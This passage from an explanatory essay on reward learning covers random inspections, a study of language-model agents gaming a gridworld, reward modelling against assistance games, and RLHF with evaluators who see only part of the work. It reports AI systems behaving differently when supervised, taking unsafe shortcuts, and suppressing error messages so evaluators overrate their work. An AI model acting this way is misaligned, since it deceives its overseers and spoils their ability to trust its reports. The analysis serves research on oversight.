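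Leike and colleagues suggest another remedy, random inspections that the agent can't predict. If the chance of an inspection is $p$, the short route earns $47 - 30p$ on average. This is less than 41 when $p$ is above 0.2, so inspecting a little over a fifth of the episodes would be enough. The inspections work even though they give the agent no information about what the supervisor wants in the other episodes, but they stop working if the agent learns to predict them.

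### The same grid with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the grid as text to four language models from 2025. All four preferred the short route with or without a supervisor. GPT-5-mini, for example, received an average reward of 28.09 but had a hidden score of 13.39. Çağatan and Zhao regard this as specification gaming, which means scoring well on an objective as written while missing its purpose.

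The results are also consistent with GPT-5-mini innocently taking the short route without paying attention to the supervisor. An agent that always does this receives 32 on average and has a hidden score of 17. GPT-5-mini was about four points below both figures, as one would expect if it headed straight for the goal but wasted a few steps. The prompt described the available moves but not the goal, the rewards or the danger of the tile, so the model may not have known there was anything to exploit. In another grid, where a boat should complete laps, telling a different model the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, out of roughly 45.

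The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the rewards the agent receives. They used GRPO, which runs the model several times from the same starting point and reinforces the runs that earn more than the group's average reward. Suppose four runs start without a supervisor, and three of them take the short route. The rewards are 47, 47, 47 and 41, with an average of 45.5, so training makes the short route more likely. Training on the hidden scores of 17, 17, 17 and 41 would have made it less likely.

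GRPO also divides each run's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group, so a small visible gain can still have a large effect on training. The short route's advantage of 6 pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction as the hidden difference of 24 would have pushed it in the right one.

After training, the largest model received a reward of about 40 and had a hidden score of about 25. If the supervisor was present in half of the test episodes, a model that always took the short route couldn't have received more than 32. The largest model therefore seems to have learned to go around the tile when supervised and cross it otherwise.

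Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying the models settle on the shortcut before they discover the safe route. This may be true of the smallest models, whose hidden scores stayed near zero. But even perfect exploration wouldn't teach a model to take the long route when the supervisor is absent, since the model would only discover that the long route earns 6 less. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and finer-grained credit for individual steps didn't help. A language model that can tell tests from ordinary use has the same incentive if only the tests carry a penalty.

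### Two ways to learn from a person

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a task as a POMDP without rewards, together with some channel through which the user can communicate what she wants. A policy solves the task if it behaves as she intends. The user's intentions therefore take the place of a hidden environment reward, and the formal statement doesn't specify them.

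Their solution, reward modelling, has two parts. One program learns a reward model from the user's feedback, which may be scores, comparisons or demonstrations. Another uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high reward under that model. Both run at the same time, and the user doesn't have to judge every step, which would be impractical for agents that need weeks of experience.

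The reinforcement learning program never encounters a missing reward, because the reward model always supplies a number. This is convenient but risky, because the program can't tell from the number whether the owner has judged that mess a hundred times or never seen it. If the model correctly rates 99 ways of cleaning the kitchen between 0 and 1 but wrongly rates the hundredth at 3, a good learner will find the hundredth and use it every night.

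Leike and colleagues hope to avoid such errors by giving the reward model enough of the right feedback. They assume the model can learn the user's intentions accurately, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They present this as a research direction and don't guarantee that it will work.

The main alternative is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed in 2016. It includes the person in the task. Let $\theta$ stand for what the owner wants and $r_\theta$ for the reward function that goes with it. A reward-modelling robot fits an estimate $\hat\theta$ to her feedback and then looks for the policy that achieves

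$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{\hat\theta}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

In an assistance game, the robot has a prior $P$ over $\theta$ and looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\pi^H_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\theta(s_t, a^H_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the owner's action, and $\pi^H_\theta$ describes how she behaves if she wants $\theta$. She and the robot are trying to maximise the same reward, but only she knows $\theta$. Once $\pi^H_\theta$ is fixed, the robot faces the same kind of POMDP as the Bayesian robot that didn't know whether its owner minded spills, and everything she says and does counts as an observation, not only her marks.

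In an assistance game, the robot can plan around what it will learn later. Suppose the owner comes home at six and is equally likely to want soup or a stir-fry. The right dish earns a reward of 10 if it is on time and 6 if it is late, and the wrong dish earns 0. Both dishes begin with chopped vegetables. A robot that picks a dish and starts cooking has an expected reward of 5, and one that does nothing until she says what she wants gets 6. A robot that chops the vegetables and asks her at six can serve the right dish on time and get 10.

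A robot in an assistance game finds this plan by itself because its calculation includes her answer. A reward-modelling robot can also update its estimate at six, but at five its policy treats the current estimate as final, so it has no reason to keep both dishes possible. The robot in the assistance game can also skip questions whose answers wouldn't affect dinner. If she has told it that she wants soup, it doesn't need to ask how spicy she likes her stir-fry. And if she walks in carrying fresh noodles, it can infer that she probably wants the stir-fry, even if the designer hasn't labelled this as feedback.

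Because $\theta$ is fixed before the robot acts, the robot also can't gain by steering her towards an easier answer, the way the child gained by choosing which parent to ask.

One objection to assistance games is that they need too much computation. The Bayesian planners had trouble with a few dozen states, even though they only had to consider a small set of possible rewards. A general assistant would need a prior over everything its users might want, and a plan for every way its belief might change.

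The other objection concerns the model of the person, $\pi^H_\theta$. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. A learner also cannot work out both a person's values and her way of acting on them without further assumptions. If the owner sees a spill and says nothing, the learner cannot tell from her silence whether she doesn't mind or is too polite to complain.

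Reward modelling faces the same objection, because it also needs a rule for turning a person's feedback into rewards. Lang and colleagues treat learning from human feedback as a special case of assistance. But a wrong model of the person can do more damage when the robot also uses it to plan. A robot that expects its owner to object to bad ideas may act on a risky one because it is sure she would stop it.

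### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The most common form of reward modelling for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on it. The usual assumption is that a person who compares two sequences of events, $\vec s$ and $\vec s\,'$, with returns $G(\vec s)$ and $G(\vec s\,')$, prefers the first with probability

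$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\vec s) - G(\vec s\,'))}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks the better one. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 2, she picks the better sequence 88% of the time. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the difference between any two returns, and those differences determine the best policy. An evaluator who sees everything and chooses this way never needs to give a numerical reward.

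Lang and colleagues examine what happens when a human evaluator sees only part of the work. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log afterwards. After installing some drivers, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA (a package for running programs on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed.

In one version of the example, the return is 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful installation, −4 for a failure that appears in the log, and −5 for a hidden failure. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values such a log at $(1 - 5)/2 = -2$. She values a failure that appears in the log at −4, so she prefers the log without CUDA. If half of all attempts succeed, the three policies compare as follows.

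| Policy | True expected return | Expected return according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the assistant to suppress its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant improves its rating by making the evaluator overestimate its work. More generally, if hiding a failure makes it worse by $r$, and the evaluator gives a hidden failure the probability $p_H$, suppression pays whenever

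$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

When $r = 1$, honest logging is the better choice only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

Greater suspicion can also lead RLHF to a worse policy. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so that the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4, although its true return is 1, and correctly values an honest attempt at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the log is determined entirely by what happened, and RLHF replaces a truly optimal policy with a worse one, the new policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

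The problem arises because the evaluator's belief stays the same while the assistant's policy changes. Once the assistant always suppresses its errors, every silent log comes from a failure, and an evaluator who knew this would value such a log at −5. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy would judge it correctly on average, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

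The learner receives a judgement of every log it shows the evaluator, so it never receives ⊥ in place of a reward. Some of the judgements are wrong, as with a corrupted reward sensor. The assistant may know that the installation failed, but the evaluator does not see the work itself.

### Telling the learner what the evaluator believes

If the learner knew how the evaluator interprets each log, it could treat a high rating for a silent log as evidence of what she imagined rather than what happened. Lang and colleagues tested this by giving the learner the exact beliefs of a simulated evaluator. In a second task, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical package. A quiet installation leaves no trace in the log if it succeeds, and the evaluator dislikes long logs.

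| Setting | Standard RLHF learns to | Learner that knows the beliefs learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, moderate suspicion | suppress errors | suppress errors | install with normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% success, high suspicion | install with normal logging | stop after the drivers | stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, trusting evaluator | stop after Python | install quietly | install quietly |
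| NumPy, 50% success, distrustful evaluator | install with a long log | install quietly | install quietly |

The informed learner found the best policy in three settings, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the informed learner's success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because the feedback there didn't fully determine the returns.

The same ambiguity explains the failure in the first setting. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two from the evaluator's feedback. If she considers them equally likely, true returns of 11 for both fit her feedback as well as returns of 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed. A learner that infers the second pair will suppress errors even with an exact model of her beliefs.

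In general, let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix that converts the returns of all possible sequences of events into the evaluator's expected return for each log. The learner can't distinguish $G$ from $G + G'$ if $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$ and some reward function could produce $G'$. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences $G'$ the ambiguity. In the NumPy task it contains only zero, so the feedback determines every return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

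*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. It does so because a real evaluator doesn't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. She judges code by the features she believes it has, but the code's true return depends on its actual features.

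Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability is worth −5. An evaluator who misses the vulnerability in a valid program rates it at 2. If she never notices vulnerabilities, her ratings contain no information about how bad they are, and are even consistent with a reward for adding more. But if she spots a vulnerability in a second valid program and rates it at −3, the learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5. It can then lower the first program's value to −3, even though she rated it at 2.

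This seems a promising way to learn more from fallible evaluators, but the learner has to know that the first program contains a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. Lang and Forré propose taking both facts from large pretrained models. The true features would come from a capable model's internal representations. The features the evaluator believes are there would come from either the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this simulation of her beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments. The evaluator must also notice every kind of flaw at least sometimes.

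### Rewards in training and in use

Language models now get their training rewards from several sources. Çağatan and Zhao describe RLHF and related methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also learn from verifiable rewards. These come from automatic checks, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running tests on a program. In other cases, another language model judges the answer. Developers keep the training details of their leading models private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training relies on each source.

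Training with a learned reward model closely resembles semi-supervised reinforcement learning, because people judge some outputs and the reward model estimates the reward for the rest. With an automatic check, the learner observes a reward every time, so an ordinary MDP describes the training well. But a program can pass all its tests and still contain a vulnerability. The learner then sees a success instead of a missing reward, so it has no more warning than the agent that crossed the yellow tile without a supervisor.

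In ordinary use, a language model receives no training reward, and its weights stay the same whether its answer was helpful or wrong. Users can sometimes click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Lang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train models on this feedback. But they also note that ChatGPT users don't see the web pages the model has read. A user who likes a summary without having read the original is in much the same position as the evaluator with the log.

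A monitored MDP can represent this situation with a monitor that is on during training and off afterwards. This makes explicit that the unscored conversations count, which is useful because the model is built for them. But much of the rest of the framework goes unused. A model with fixed weights can't learn from a reward it asks for, so the developer decides before release how many judgements to pay for. Separating the environment from the monitor also doesn't guarantee that training carries over. Users may ask for things that never came up in training, which is the problem the plant-watering agent had with cacti.

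An assistance game better describes what happens within a conversation. The user knows what she wants, the model doesn't, and each message she sends is evidence of what she wants. A model that asks which files she still needs before deleting a folder is behaving as a good assistant in the game would. It can learn to do this without solving the game, because evaluators can prefer answers that include a sensible question. But they can only reward the question if they can tell it was needed, which may depend on files they never see.

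Neither framework, as usually stated, is enough for work that the evaluator sees only in part. A monitor reports on a single step, whereas the evaluator judges a whole log. The standard assistance game includes the evaluator's hidden wishes but doesn't by itself specify her mistaken beliefs. Both frameworks need an added account of what she sees and how she interprets it, because the learner can't recover this from her ratings. In the CUDA example, she values a silent log at −2 whether she thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely and subtracts 1 for the hiding itself, or thinks a hidden failure is 60% likely and subtracts nothing for the hiding.

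The developer could also find ways to see more of what the model did. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few laborious judgements based on the full record with many quick ones based on the log, or letting the evaluator question the model about what it did. She would see the suppressed error in the full record. Questioning the model would help only if she could rely on its answers.
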